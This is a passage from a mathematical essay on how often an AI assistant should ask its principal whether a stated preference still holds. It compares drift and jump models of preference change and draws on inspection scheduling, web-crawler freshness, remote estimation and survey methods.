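or about one jump every eleven years. If the assistant knew only that 90% of people like the principal still preferred A after 2.44 years, both models would fit that fact equally well. They would still give it different dates for asking again:

| Confidence required | Drift, margin 2 | Drift, margin 4 | Jumps, any margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.42 years | 1.7 years | 0.02 years |
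| 99% | 0.74 years | 3.0 years | 0.22 years |
| 95% | 1.5 years | 5.9 years | 1.15 years |
| 90% | 2.4 years | 9.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 75% | 8.8 years | 35 years | 7.6 years |
| 60% | 62 years | 249 years | 18 years |

For a margin of 2, the choice of model hardly matters while confidence is between 95% and 75%. The curves stay within 2.3 percentage points of each other for the first eight years, and they cross again after 5.3 years.

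Those few points matter a great deal when the assistant needs to be nearly certain. If a wrong choice would be a hundred times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should ask once the chance of error passes 1%, which takes almost nine months under drift and less than three under jumps. If a wrong choice would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%, which takes five months under drift and eight days under jumps. After three months, the chance of error is about 3 in 100,000 under drift and 1.1% under jumps, about 360 times higher.

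The models also differ after very long absences, because the drift curve approaches one half much more slowly than the jump curve. After thirty years, confidence in A is 64% under drift and 53% under jumps. Instructions in a trust or a will can easily be that old, though few assistants will wait that long for an answer.

The gap at high confidence depends on the January answer being exact. If that answer had an error variance of 0.5, confidence would fall to 99% after 2.9 months under drift and 2.0 months under jumps. Measurement error removes most of the grace period, so the two models then imply similar times to ask again.

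The comparison also depends on where the two curves are set to meet. If they met at 99% confidence instead of 90%, the jump hazard would be only 0.027 per year, and the jump curve would take 8.2 years to fall to 90%. Jumps would then be the less worrying assumption for most ordinary decisions.

### What a stronger preference buys

In the drift model, the time until confidence falls to 99% grows with the square of the margin. Doubling the margin from 2 to 4 therefore extends that time from nine months to three years, while in the jump model it stays at two and a half months.

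For weak preferences the order reverses, and the date for asking again comes sooner under drift than under jumps. At 99% confidence the two models give the same date when the margin is about 1.1, and at 95% when it is about 1.8.

### The same average error from different mistakes

An assistant might hope to avoid choosing a model by tracking only how far, on average, the preference has moved from its estimate. Under drift, the expected squared distance after an absence of t is σ²t. Under jumps, it is

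D(1 − exp(−λt)) ≈ Dλt for short absences,

where D is the average squared size of a jump. In the running example a redrawn preference has mean 0 and variance 4, so its expected squared distance from 2 is 2² + 4, or 8. Both expressions begin as straight lines, and they have the same slope if Dλ = σ². With σ² at 1, that requires a hazard of 0.125, slightly higher than the one in the table above. The expected squared error is then almost identical after a month, but it comes from very different events:

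| After one month | Drift | Jumps (λ = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Chance of a change larger than 0.1 | 73% | 1.0% |
| Chance of a change larger than 1 | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a change larger than 2 | 4 in a trillion | 0.5% |

If preferences drift, the estimate is almost certainly a little wrong, whereas if they jump, it is exactly right in about 99 cases out of a hundred and badly wrong in the other. A single measure of spread, such as the ratings deviation in chess, would be the same in both cases.

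Whether the difference matters depends on the task. If the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, the expected harm is the same under drift and jumps, at least for short absences. If only large errors do harm, as in the choice between A and B, jumps are far more dangerous. Over longer absences, the expected squared error levels off at 8 under jumps, while under drift it passes 8 after eight years and keeps growing.

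### How often to ask

The dates so far mark when the assistant's confidence falls below a fixed requirement. If the assistant can reach the principal, it can instead work out a regular interval between check-ins, when it asks again. Let k be the loss from asking once, including the interruption to the principal, and let L be the loss per year while the assistant acts on a wrong preference. Each check-in yields an exact answer, and the assistant changes its choice if necessary. A check-in also gives some information about the rate of change, but these formulas don't include the value of that information.

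Under jumps, the chance that A is wrong at time t is (1 − q)(1 − exp(−λt)), or about (1 − q)λt for short intervals. Added up over an interval of length T, the expected loss is L(1 − q)λT²/2. Dividing this loss and the cost of one question by T gives the average cost per year:

k/T + L(1 − q)λT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

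T ≈ √(2k/(Lλ(1 − q))).

If asking a question is as bad as acting on the wrong preference for 1% of a year (3.65 days), k/L is 0.01. With λ at 0.092 and q at one half, the assistant should ask roughly every eight months. If asking is four times as bad, the interval doubles, and if the hazard is four times as high, the interval halves.

Maintenance engineers worked out the same rule for machines that can break down without anyone noticing. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, considers a machine with a constant chance of failure, where only an inspection reveals whether it still works. In the assistant's terms, his exact condition for the best interval is

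(1 + λT) exp(−λT) = 1 − δ, with δ = kλ/(L(1 − q)).

In Baker's example, the machine earns $1,000 a day and fails once in 100 days on average. A repair costs $5,000 and an inspection $100. Inspecting every 4.66 days is best and yields $906 a day, compared with $845 for inspecting daily and $894 for inspecting every ten days. Choosing an interval that is wrong by a factor of two therefore loses fairly little, which is reassuring for an assistant that can only guess at its principal's hazard.

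The square-root rule approximates Baker's condition for small δ. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, compares several such approximations and finds that the simpler ones fail when inspections are expensive. For Baker's main example, the square root gives 4.59 days, which is close enough. When an inspection costs $90,000, the exact answer is 468 days and the square root gives only 138. If δ reaches 1, it is never worthwhile for the assistant to ask. With the hazard used here, that happens when a question does as much harm as five and a half years of acting on the wrong preference.

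Baker also found that the best interval is longer when repairs cost more. For an assistant, the repair cost corresponds to the cost of acting on the new answer, such as the fee for moving a pension. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2011), in *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs*, study a firm that pays to review whether its price is still right and pays again if it changes the price.

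### Check-ins under drift

For drift, the simplest case is a choice from a range, such as the thermostat setting, where the loss grows with the square of the error. L is now the loss per year for an error of one unit. The expected loss over an interval is Lσ²T²/2, so the same argument gives

T = √(2k/(Lσ²)).

With k/L at 0.01 again, the interval is 52 days. Under squared loss, the rule for jumps has the same form, with Dλ in place of σ². If Dλ equals σ² and the interval is short, the assistant should ask equally often whichever model is true.

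This rule does not carry over to a choice between A and B. It relies on losses that begin as soon as the preference moves, whereas a small movement does no harm when only the sign matters. During the grace period the expected loss is practically zero, so the assistant gains nothing by asking. If every check-in found the same margin m, the best interval would satisfy

(m²/σ²) · (φ(a)/a − Φ(−a)) = k/L, with a = m/(σ√T),

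where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a margin of 2 and k/L at 0.01, this gives ten months, by which time confidence has fallen to 98.5%. For a margin of 4 it gives about 2.4 years.

The cost of asking affects the interval much less under drift than under jumps. If that cost fell to a hundredth of its current value, the interval under jumps would shrink tenfold, from eight months to 24 days, while the interval under drift, with a margin of 2, would shrink only from ten months to four.

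Under drift, the margin will differ at each check-in, so the assistant shouldn't keep to a fixed timetable. If the principal's answer has fallen from 2 to 0.3, the assistant should ask again within weeks. If it has risen to 3, the assistant can wait longer than before. Under jumps with a constant hazard, and with q at one half, the answer doesn't affect when to ask next.

### Keeping copies of web pages fresh

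Search engines face the jump version of this problem. They store copies of web pages, which change without notice, so a program called a crawler has to revisit each page to check whether the copy is still current. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assume that each page changes at random with a constant hazard λ. A copy of age t is then still current with probability exp(−λt), which is the assistant's confidence curve with q set to zero.

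Averaged over a regular interval T, the probability that the copy is current, which they call its freshness, is

(1 − exp(−λT))/(λT).

A crawler that visits each page at regular intervals, as often as the page changes on average, keeps 63% of its copies current, because some pages change twice between visits and others not at all. If it picks pages at random at the same average rate, it keeps 50% current. To reach 80% with regular visits, it must visit about twice as often as the pages change. For a preference with a hazard of 0.092 per year, reaching 80% means asking once every five years.

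More surprisingly, Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that when a crawler can make only a limited number of visits, visiting every page equally often is always at least as good as visiting each page in proportion to how often it changes. They explain why with two pages, one of which changes nine times a day and the other once. If the crawler can make only one visit, refreshing the slow page gains an average of a quarter of a day of freshness. Refreshing the fast page gains only 1/36 of a day, because the new copy soon goes out of date.

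The best policy goes further and leaves some pages unvisited. When five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day in total, the best rates are 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 visits a day for the first four pages and zero for the page that changes most often.

To test their assumptions, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the times between changes closely followed the exponential pattern that a constant hazard implies. They then used the observed rates to predict the freshness of a collection of 100 million pages, with one visit per page per month on average. Proportional visiting would keep 12% of the copies current, equal visiting 57% and the best policy 62%, so most of the improvement comes from not visiting fast-changing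 pages more often than others. They calculated these figures from roughly grouped change rates and did not run the three policies against each other.

Similarly, an assistant with many questions and a principal of limited patience should not use most of its questions on whatever changes fastest, such as what the principal feels like eating. But the advice to give up on such preferences depends on measuring freshness, which counts a copy that went out of date an hour ago the same as one that went out of date last year. When Cho and Garcia-Molina instead minimise how long copies have been out of date, the best policy visits pages that change faster slightly more often and abandons none of them. Unlike the crawler, the assistant can often wait to ask until just before it has to act.

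Some preferences also matter more than others. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, give each page an importance μ as well as a change rate Δ. For visits at random times, they show that the best rate for each page is

c√(μΔ) − Δ,

where c is a constant that makes the rates add up to the number of visits available. The crawler drops any page whose importance is too low relative to its change rate. Their method finds the solution quickly even for very large collections, and in experiments a regular schedule built from it achieved 99% of the best possible freshness.

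A small example shows how this would work for an assistant whose principal will answer two questions a year:

| Preference | Importance | Changes per year | Questions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | 10 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| Diet | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Background music | 1 | 12 | 0 |

The assistant asks about the pension fund and diet almost equally often, although diet changes ten times as often. It never asks about music. All these schedules need the change rates as inputs. Web crawlers must estimate those rates from their own visits, and *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) covers how to do this.

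Crawlers sometimes receive hints that a page has changed. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) checked websites' own update notices for pages whose signals an earlier study had assumed were perfect. Fewer than 20% of the notices corresponded to a real change, and fewer than half of the real changes came with a notice. They convert each hint into extra elapsed time, and the crawler revisits a page when its "effective" elapsed time, which includes this extra time, passes a threshold.

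When changes are rare, even an unreliable signal can lower confidence as much as years of silence. Suppose the hazard is 0.092 per year, and a signal accompanies half of all changes but is right only 20% of the time. One such signal multiplies the chance that the old preference survives by 0.8, as would almost five more years without a signal. Time without a signal counts only half as much as it would if no signals existed, because half of all changes would have produced one.

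A preference, unlike a web page, may well return to its old value. *Query-Based Sampling of Heterogeneous CTMCs* (2023) covers sources that jump among a fixed set of states and distinguishes three ways to judge an old reading. Under "fresh when sampled", any change makes the reading stale until the next sample, which is the same as setting q to zero. Under "fresh when equal", the reading counts as correct again if the source returns to it. Under "fresh when close", a reading near the current value gets partial credit, which would suit the thermostat better than the choice between A and B. For an assistant that only needs to act correctly, "fresh when sampled" overstates the loss and leads to too many questions.

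### Watching a random walk from a distance

The drift version of the problem arises when a sensor reports a constantly changing quantity to a distant receiver. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) models the quantity as Brownian motion and limits how often the sensor may report. The receiver uses the latest report as its estimate until the next one arrives, and the aim is to minimise the average squared error.

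The best policy depends on whether the person or system choosing when to report can see the quantity. If not, only the age of the last report matters, and when delays are negligible, the best policy is to report at regular intervals. With f reports a year and variance growing by 1 per year, the variance rises steadily from 0 to 1/f between reports, so the average squared error is 1/(2f).

If the sensor can observe the quantity, it should report only when the quantity has moved a certain distance from the last reported value. A random walk with a variance of 1 per year takes a² years on average to move a distance a in either direction, so setting a² to 1/f gives an average of f reports a year. Sun and colleagues show that the average squared error is then a²/6, or 1/(6f), one third of the error from regular reports. The error is lower because the sensor reports when the receiver's estimate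 is poor, whereas a fixed schedule sends many reports when little has changed.

An assistant can't see its principal's preference, so by itself it can only use the time elapsed to decide when to ask again. The principal can see the preference change, so in January the two could agree that the principal will write whenever it has moved by a certain amount. If each message is as burdensome as a question, with k/L still at 0.01 and squared loss, the best threshold is about half a unit. The principal would then write every three months on average, whereas the assistant would have to ask every 52 days. The total burden of messages and errors would fall by 42%.

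Such an agreement also changes what the assistant can infer from silence. If the principal has promised to write after any movement of one unit, and hasn't written, the preference is still between 1 and 3. The assistant can then be sure that A is right, however long the principal has been away.

That certainty depends on the principal noticing small changes in what they want and still being able to write. The arrangement would probably work better for jumps, since people are more likely to notice an abrupt change of mind. If the principal reliably reported every jump, regular check-ins would be unnecessary.

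Checking one's own preferences takes effort, even for a willing principal. Yavaşcan, Çıtır and Uysal (2024), in *Optimal Sampling under Cost for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process*, assign separate penalties to taking a measurement and to sending it. The sensor chooses when to take each measurement instead of watching continuously, and sometimes discards the result because the quantity has moved too little to justify a message. In simulations, this produced smaller errors than regular sampling, especially when delays varied widely. A principal could likewise review their wishes now and then, and write only if they had changed enough to matter.

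Delays also affect when to ask again. Sun and colleagues prove that the sensor should never take a new sample while the previous one is still on its way. Even when reports are free and unlimited, it should often wait after one arrives before sending the next, because a report sent at once adds almost no new information and occupies the channel while the quantity keeps changing. When the sampler can't see the quantity, sending the next sample immediately is best if delays are constant, but not if they vary enough. *Utilizing the Perceived Age to Maximize Freshness in Query-Based Update Systems* (2026) finds that waiting between queries also brings large gains for sources that jump. If the principal sometimes replies the same day and sometimes after two months, the assistant shouldn't send its next question the moment an answer arrives.

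Other researchers have relaxed the assumption of a single, unbounded random walk. Ornee and Sun (2019), in *Sampling and Remote Estimation for the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process through Queues*, extend the problem to a quantity that is pulled back towards a baseline, as a preference might be. *Optimal Sampling and Scheduling for Remote Fusion Estimation of Correlated Wiener Processes* (2025) considers several random walks that tend to move together. If the scheduler always samples the walk with the oldest reading, timing the samples by age alone also minimises the squared error in the long run. An assistant with several related questions could therefore ask about whichever answer was oldest.

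A principal might also write only when their preference reaches a new extreme, for example to say that they have never wanted a garden so much. Luo, Ephremides and Pappas (2026), in *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information*, analyse a sensor that reports only when a random walk goes beyond its previous range by a set amount. The expected number of messages grows only with the square root of the time elapsed, so they become rarer. Later messages also tend to repeat the direction of the one before. The tenth has only a 1 in 11 chance of reversing direction.

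Under this rule, the assistant shouldn't keep its estimate at the last reported value. After a message that reports a new high, a small further rise would trigger another message, but a large fall would not. The longer the assistant goes without a message, the more likely the preference has moved back into its earlier range. Luo and colleagues calculate that accounting for this eventually makes the estimate's average squared error 82% lower than keeping it at the last report.

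## Gradual change that looks abrupt, and models that combine drift with jumps

Whether a change of preference looks gradual or abrupt depends partly on what the assistant can observe. Suppose the principal's preference for A over B drifts from 2 to 0.1 over three years and then, within a week, to −0.1. The last change is small, but an observer who sees only the principal's choices would see three years of A and then a sudden switch to B.

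### When a drifting preference first flips

Mathematicians call the time at which a random walk first reaches a given point its first-passage time. Here that point is zero. A drifting preference is twice as likely to have crossed zero at some time as to be negative now, so if the January answer was exact, the probability that it has never flipped is

S(t) = 1 − 2Φ(−m/(σ√t)) = erf(m/(σ√(2t))).

The error function, erf, is a rescaled version of Φ, with erf(z) = 2Φ(z√2) − 1. Physicists use the same curve for a particle that diffuses until it hits a boundary and disappears. *First-passage time statistics for non-linear diffusion* (2022) writes it with a diffusion constant D, which equals σ²/2, and gives the density of the first-passage time. In the symbols used here, that density is

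f(t) = m/(σ√(2πt³)) · exp(−m²/(2σ²t)).

Dividing f(t) by S(t) gives the hazard of a first flip. For a margin of 2 and a drift rate of 1 per year:

| Absence | Never flipped so far | Hazard per year | 1/(2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | above 99.9% | 0.2% | 200% |
| 1 year | 95.4% | 11.3% | 50% |
| 18 months | 89.8% | 12.8% | 33% |
| 4 years | 68.3% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| 16 years | 38.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
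| 64 years | 19.7% | 0.77% | 0.78% |

The hazard starts at zero because the preference needs time to move 2 units. It peaks after about eighteen months, then falls because the preferences that have not flipped by then have mostly moved away from zero. After a long time, it is roughly 1/(2t), whatever the margin or the drift rate. The peak is at about 0.38m²/σ², which is six days for a margin of 0.2 and six years for a margin of 4. The hazard therefore seems to fall almost from the start for a weak preference and to rise for years for a strong one.

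Divorce rates among Norwegian couples follow a similar pattern, rising in the early years of marriage and later declining somewhat. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, mention two common explanations: a typical crisis after a few years, and the early departure of the most fragile couples. They add a third, that a hidden quantity wanders back and forth until it reaches a boundary. Such wandering could also produce the falling hazards in Kuhn's party preferences and in the juice purchases, so those hazards don't prove that the preferences jumped.

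Drift can even produce a constant hazard. If the hidden quantity also has a steady trend of μ per year towards the boundary, Aalen and Gjessing show that the hazard levels off at μ²/(2σ²). A principal whose liking for A weakened by an average of half a unit a year, with the usual random movements, would eventually have a constant 12.5% hazard a year of a first flip without ever changing abruptly.

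Without such a trend, the survival curve has a heavy tail, falling more slowly at long times than any exponential. Half of all preferences with a margin of 2 flip within 8.8 years, and the rest are certain to flip eventually. *A First Look at First-Passage Processes* (2022) explains that the average time to the first flip is nevertheless infinite, so an assistant should not schedule check-ins by that average.

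### Flipped at some point, or flipped now

The assistant usually needs to know whether A is right today, and a preference that has flipped at some point has an even chance of favouring A now, so

C(t) = S(t) + (1 − S(t))/2.

This is the jump model's formula with q set to one half. So on any single date, the probability that a drifting preference favours A is exactly the same as in a jump model with the hazard in the table.

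The two models differ after the first flip. A week after a drifting preference crosses zero, its standard deviation around indifference is only 0.14, so it may well cross again soon, and the principal would hardly mind getting the other option. After a jump in the running example, the new preference has a standard deviation of 2 and lasts ten years on average. If the harm of a wrong choice depends on how strongly the principal objects to it, a wrong choice soon after a flip is much less harmful under drift than under jumps.

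If the principal must have preferred A throughout, the assistant has to ask sooner. For a margin of 2, the probability that the preference has never flipped falls to 99% after 7.2 months, whereas the probability that A is right on the day takes 8.9 months to fall that far.

### Shoppers who tire of what they buy

A gradual process can abruptly change the preference itself, as well as the choice. *Modeling Preference Change through Brand Satiation* (Terui and Hasegawa, 2013) linked changes in shoppers' tastes to the gradual effect of past purchases. In a later version, *A Threshold Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation* (Terui, Hasegawa and Allenby, 2015), a shopper's hidden level of satiation follows a random walk from one purchase to the next. Below a threshold, satiation predictably reduces the benefit of buying more of the same, but the shopper's tastes for the different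 varieties stay fixed. Above the threshold, tastes take new values that depend on satiation and chance but not on the old tastes.

The researchers gave 101 students $2 a week for seven weeks to spend on eight varieties of corn chips, and let them keep what they did not spend. They compared models by a score that penalises complexity, where lower is better. A model with fixed tastes scored 11,068, one in which tastes followed a random walk scored 8,649, and the threshold model scored 8,170. By the paper's own figures, the models with changing tastes scored 21% to 26% lower than the fixed model, although its text puts the difference at about 80%. Most of the improvement came from letting tastes change, and the threshold added a smaller gain.

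The threshold mattered more in a larger test. Terui, Hasegawa and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation*, used two years of purchases from one store in Massachusetts, by 607 households that bought soft drinks and 387 that bought yogurt. They held back each household's last purchase and tried to predict it:

| Model | Prediction error, soft drinks | Prediction error, yogurt |
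|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 3.10 | 6.04 |
| Random walk | 3.16 | 5.97 |
| Threshold, old tastes erased | 1.98 | 3.35 |
| Best threshold model that keeps some influence of old tastes | 1.65 | 3.01 |

Drift alone hardly improved the predictions, while the threshold cut the error by 36% for soft drinks and 45% for yogurt. The last row suggests that part of the earlier preference remains after a switch, although the model that erases old tastes fitted the rest of the data better.

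However, these switches are not rare events separated by long stable periods. In the corn-chip experiment, the average estimated probability that a student's tastes changed between one purchase and the next was 79%. Most soft-drink households had either very stable tastes or constantly changing ones. Tiring of a snack is also a poor guide to how someone might change their mind about a pension. The studies do show that a model in which a drifting quantity triggers a switch can predict better than one with drift alone.

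### Small movements and occasional large ones

A preference may also drift and jump independently. *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* (Merton, 1976) introduced the standard model of this kind, the jump-diffusion, for share prices. In that model, ordinary news constantly moves a price a little, while important news arrives at random moments and moves it a lot. In the assistant's version, the preference drifts at rate σ² and also shifts at random moments, with hazard λ, by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance δ². Each shift is added to the old preference, unlike a redraw.

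If exactly n jumps have happened, the variance of the assistant's belief is v₀ + σ²t + nδ². The number of jumps has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, so on average the variance is

V(t) = v₀ + (σ² + λδ²)t.

Confidence in A is the average over the possible numbers of jumps, weighted by their probabilities:

C(t) = Σₙ e^(−λt) (λt)ⁿ/n! · Φ(m/√(v₀ + σ²t + nδ²)).

With the running example's values, an exact January answer and δ at 2, jumps contribute 29% of the variance. If the hazard is ten times lower, or one jump a century on average, they contribute only 4%. The chance that A is wrong is then:

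| Absence | Drift alone | Drift and one jump a century | Drift and one jump a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 in a trillion | 0.013% | 0.13% |
| 3 months | 0.003% | 0.045% | 0.42% |
| 6 months | 0.23% | 0.32% | 1.1% |
| 1 year | 2.3% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 4 years | 15.9% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

Jumps that happen once a century account for 93% of the doubt about A after three months, but less than a tenth of it after a year. An assistant that knew the total variance but attributed all of it to drift would put the chance of error after three months at 0.004%, a tenth of the correct figure.

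Merton considers an investor who makes the same mistake about options. An option to buy a share at a price far above today's pays off only if the share rises above that price before the option expires, much as A becomes wrong only if the preference crosses zero. The investor estimates the total variance correctly but ignores jumps, and so undervalues such options, especially when they are close to expiring.

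Carr and Wu (2003), in *What Type of Process Underlies Options?*, prove that as the time left approaches zero, the value of these options shrinks exponentially fast if prices move only continuously, but only in proportion to the time left if prices move by jumps. When prices do both, the jumps determine the rate. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, showed both kinds of movement, and the strength of the jumps varied a great deal over time.

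When someone only slightly prefers one option to another, drift remains the main source of error. With a margin of 0.2, the chance of error after one month is 24.4% from drift alone and 24.6% from drift plus a jump every decade.

If jumps redraw the preference from a distribution centred on zero instead of shifting it, the formula is simpler:

C(t) = e^(−λt) Φ(m/√(v₀ + σ²t)) + (1 − e^(−λt))/2.

With one jump a decade, the chance of error after three months is then 1.2% instead of 0.42%, because a redrawn preference does not depend on the old margin.

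### Averaging over the two models

An assistant may believe that only one of the basic models is true without knowing which. It should then average their confidence curves, weighted by its credence in each. If p is its credence in drift,

C(t) = p · C_drift(t) + (1 − p) · C_jump(t).

While the principal is silent, the assistant learns nothing that would change p.

For the two curves that meet at 90% after 2.44 years, with a margin of 2, an even split gives a chance of error of

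½Φ(−2/√t) + ¼(1 − e^(−0.092t)).

The averaged chance of error reaches 1% after 5.1 months, compared with 8.9 months under drift and 2.6 under jumps. Averaging those two dates would give 5.8 months, which is slightly too late. The mistake is much larger at stricter thresholds. The averaged chance of error reaches 0.1% after 16 days, whereas the average of the two dates is 80 days. Drift contributes almost no error that early, so the averaged chance of error is half of what it would be under jumps.

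Even a small credence in jumps can matter. If the assistant's credence in them is only 10%, its confidence still takes 8.2 months to fall to 99%, but it falls to 99.9% after 2.6 months, about half the time it would take under drift alone.

### Whether the difference is only one of time scale

A sceptic could object that drift and jumps are the same process at different speeds. If the drift rate were 100 per year, the standard deviation after a year would be 10 and confidence in A only 58%, which would look like a jump to someone who asked once a year. Conversely, a hundred tiny jumps a year, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, are practically the same as the running example's drift. Carr and Wu note that price paths with and without jumps look very similar unless they are observed extremely often.

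No sharp line separates drift from jumps, as the objection says. But constant fast drift resembles a jump that happens to everyone every year, whereas in the running example's jump model, 90% of preferences are unchanged after a year and the rest may have moved a long way. Drift could imitate that pattern only if its rate varied, so that it was almost absent most of the time and very fast on rare occasions. Merton similarly notes that a variance that changes at random, without any jumps, might also explain the option prices his model was meant to account for.

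Suppose the principal's preference stays still except for an average of one week per decade, when it drifts rapidly, with a standard deviation of 2 over the week. If the principal is away for several months, the assistant can treat such a week as a jump, because the chance of error grows from the start roughly in proportion to the length of the absence, and a wide margin gives only limited protection. The objection therefore doesn't remove the difference between change spread evenly over time and change concentrated in rare episodes.

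The time scale still determines which description is useful. In Merton's model a large change is possible in any interval, however short, but a person may need a week to reconsider. If the assistant hears from the principal every day, it can track the change as a series of smaller daily movements, each with a standard deviation of about 0.76.

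## Why repeated surveys seldom tell drift from jumps

The natural source of evidence for choosing between drift and jumps is a panel survey, which asks the same people the same question in several rounds, or waves. Researchers often summarise the results with the retest correlation, the correlation across people between answers at two dates. It is 1 if the earlier answers predict the later ones perfectly and 0 if they are no help. However, one kind of drift and one kind of jumps produce exactly the same retest correlations.

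### Two processes with the same correlations

Because a pure random walk spreads without limit, a population whose opinions stay about equally varied needs a pull back towards a baseline. The standard model of such mean-reverting drift is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Suppose that the baseline is zero and that the pull closes the distance to it at a rate of θ per year. A preference that starts at x₀ is then, after t years,

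x(t) = x₀ exp(−θt) + e(t),

where e(t) is the sum of the random movements since the start, reduced by the same pull. These movements are independent of x₀. If preferences have variance s² across people at both dates, the covariance between x₀ and x(t) is s² exp(−θt), and dividing by s² gives a retest correlation of exp(−θt).

Now suppose that preferences jump with hazard λ, and that each jump brings a fresh draw with mean zero and variance s². The probability of no jump by time t is exp(−λt), and in that case x(t) equals x₀. Otherwise x(t) is independent of x₀ and adds nothing to the covariance. The covariance is therefore s² exp(−λt), and the retest correlation is exp(−λt).

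If θ equals λ, the two correlations are the same at every interval. *Anomalous transport in periodic systems driven by active fluctuations* (Białas, 2026) gives both correlations for random forces on small particles, where the jump version is called the Kubo-Anderson process.

The running example has a hazard of 0.1 per year and redraws with a variance of 4. The matching drift has θ at 0.1 and a drift rate of 2θs², or 0.8 per year. For a principal with an exact January answer of 2, the two processes imply:

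| Absence | Retest correlation under either | A wrong under mean-reverting drift | A wrong under jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.975 | 0.0005% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 0.905 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 4 years | 0.670 | 18% | 16% |
| 16 years | 0.202 | 42% | 40% |

Even exact retest correlations at every interval would not show an assistant whether the chance of error after three months was 1 in 80 or 1 in 200,000.

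More survey waves do not help if researchers look only at correlations, because drift and jumps produce the same correlation between any two dates. Measurement error doesn't separate them either, because it multiplies both sets of correlations by the question's reliability, which is the share of the variance in answers that comes from real differences between people.

A curve with some other shape would not rule out jumps. *Stochastic processes with finite correlation time* (Srokowski, 2018) describes "kangaroo processes", in which the hazard depends on the current value, and explains how to construct one for any given covariance curve. Jumps can even reproduce the correlations of a pure random walk, whose correlation with the first wave is 1/√(1 + σ²t/s²). They give the same curve if each person has a constant hazard and these hazards follow a gamma distribution across the population, with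 shape ½ and mean σ²/(2s²). The correlations could not then distinguish the two models, although the random walk would also make answers more varied over time.

### The shape of individual changes

Srokowski notes that the jump process with normal redraws resembles the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process but is not identical to it. According to Doob's theorem, as stated in *Generation of spatiotemporal correlated noise in 1+1 dimensions*, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is the only stationary Gaussian Markov process whose correlations decay exponentially. The jump process is also stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and Markov (its future depends only on its present value), so it cannot be Gaussian. The values in each wave follow a normal distribution, but the changes between waves do not.

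Kurtosis measures this difference. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width. Kurtosis is higher when most values lie close to the middle and a few lie very far out.

Let p be the chance of at least one jump between two waves. A share 1 − p of people do not change at all. For the rest, the change is the difference between two independent draws, which is normal with variance 2s². Across everyone, the variance of the changes is 2ps². A normal quantity with variance 2s² has an average fourth power of 3(2s²)², or 12s⁴, so the average across everyone is 12ps⁴. The kurtosis is therefore

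12ps⁴/(2ps²)² = 3/p.

If the hazard of a jump is 0.1 per year and waves are six months apart, the probability p of a jump between waves is 4.9% and the kurtosis of the change in preference is 61.5. Under mean-reverting drift, the kurtosis is 3 at every interval. If people answered without error, we could distinguish the models without calculating kurtosis, because 95% of people would repeat their old answer exactly under jumps and practically nobody would under drift.

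### How measurement error hides it

Real answers contain error, and so every change includes the difference between two errors. Let r be the variance of a single error divided by s², which equals (1 − reliability)/reliability. If the errors are normal and independent, the kurtosis becomes

3 + 3p(1 − p)/(p + r)².

Researchers have found a reliability of about 0.61 for questions on attitudes to risk. At that reliability, r is 0.64 and the kurtosis falls from 61.5 to 3.3. Error accounts for 93% of the variance of the changes, and because the error is bell-shaped, it hides the few real jumps.

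A large panel could still detect the difference between a kurtosis of 3 and one of 3.3. The standard error of kurtosis is about √(24/n) for n people, so with 1,100 people the difference would be two standard errors. But that test requires the errors to be exactly normal. If preferences drifted and one answer in twenty were careless, with an error 1.9 times the usual size, the kurtosis would also be 3.3. It would also rise if some people's preferences drifted faster than others'.

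Many surveys offer only yes or no, which hides the size of a change altogether. Without error, the share of people who switch sides would still help, because drift soon reverses weak preferences. With error at a reliability of 0.61, the two are almost the same:

| Share whose yes-or-no answers differ | After 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting drift, no error | 10.0% | 19.5% |
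| Jumps, no error | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Mean-reverting drift, with error | 30.3% | 33.4% |
| Jumps, with error | 30.1% | 32.9% |

### Many small changes or a few large ones

Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, study a closely related problem with real surveys. They ask whether a panel can reveal how many people changed their beliefs, by how much, and who they were. They break the average change in a population into three parts:

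average change = rate × strength × direction.

The rate is the share of people who changed, and the strength is how far they moved on average. The direction is the share of changers who moved up minus the share who moved down. An average rise of 0.2 could mean that 40% of people rose by 0.5, that 10% rose by 2, or that 50% moved by 1, 70% of them up and 30% down. For someone who started at −1.5, the old choice is still right in the first case but has a one in ten chance of being wrong in the second.

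Because single answers are unreliable, the researchers estimate the three parts indirectly, by searching for simulated populations that produce similar answers. For each respondent, they fit a curve to the yes-or-no answers over time and calculate how much the chance of a "yes" rose or fell between the first wave and the last. The distribution of these change scores is their target. They simulate a panel with a chosen rate, strength, direction and reliability, and calculate its change scores in the same way. They measure the mismatch as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They repeat this for many combinations and keep the ones that match best.

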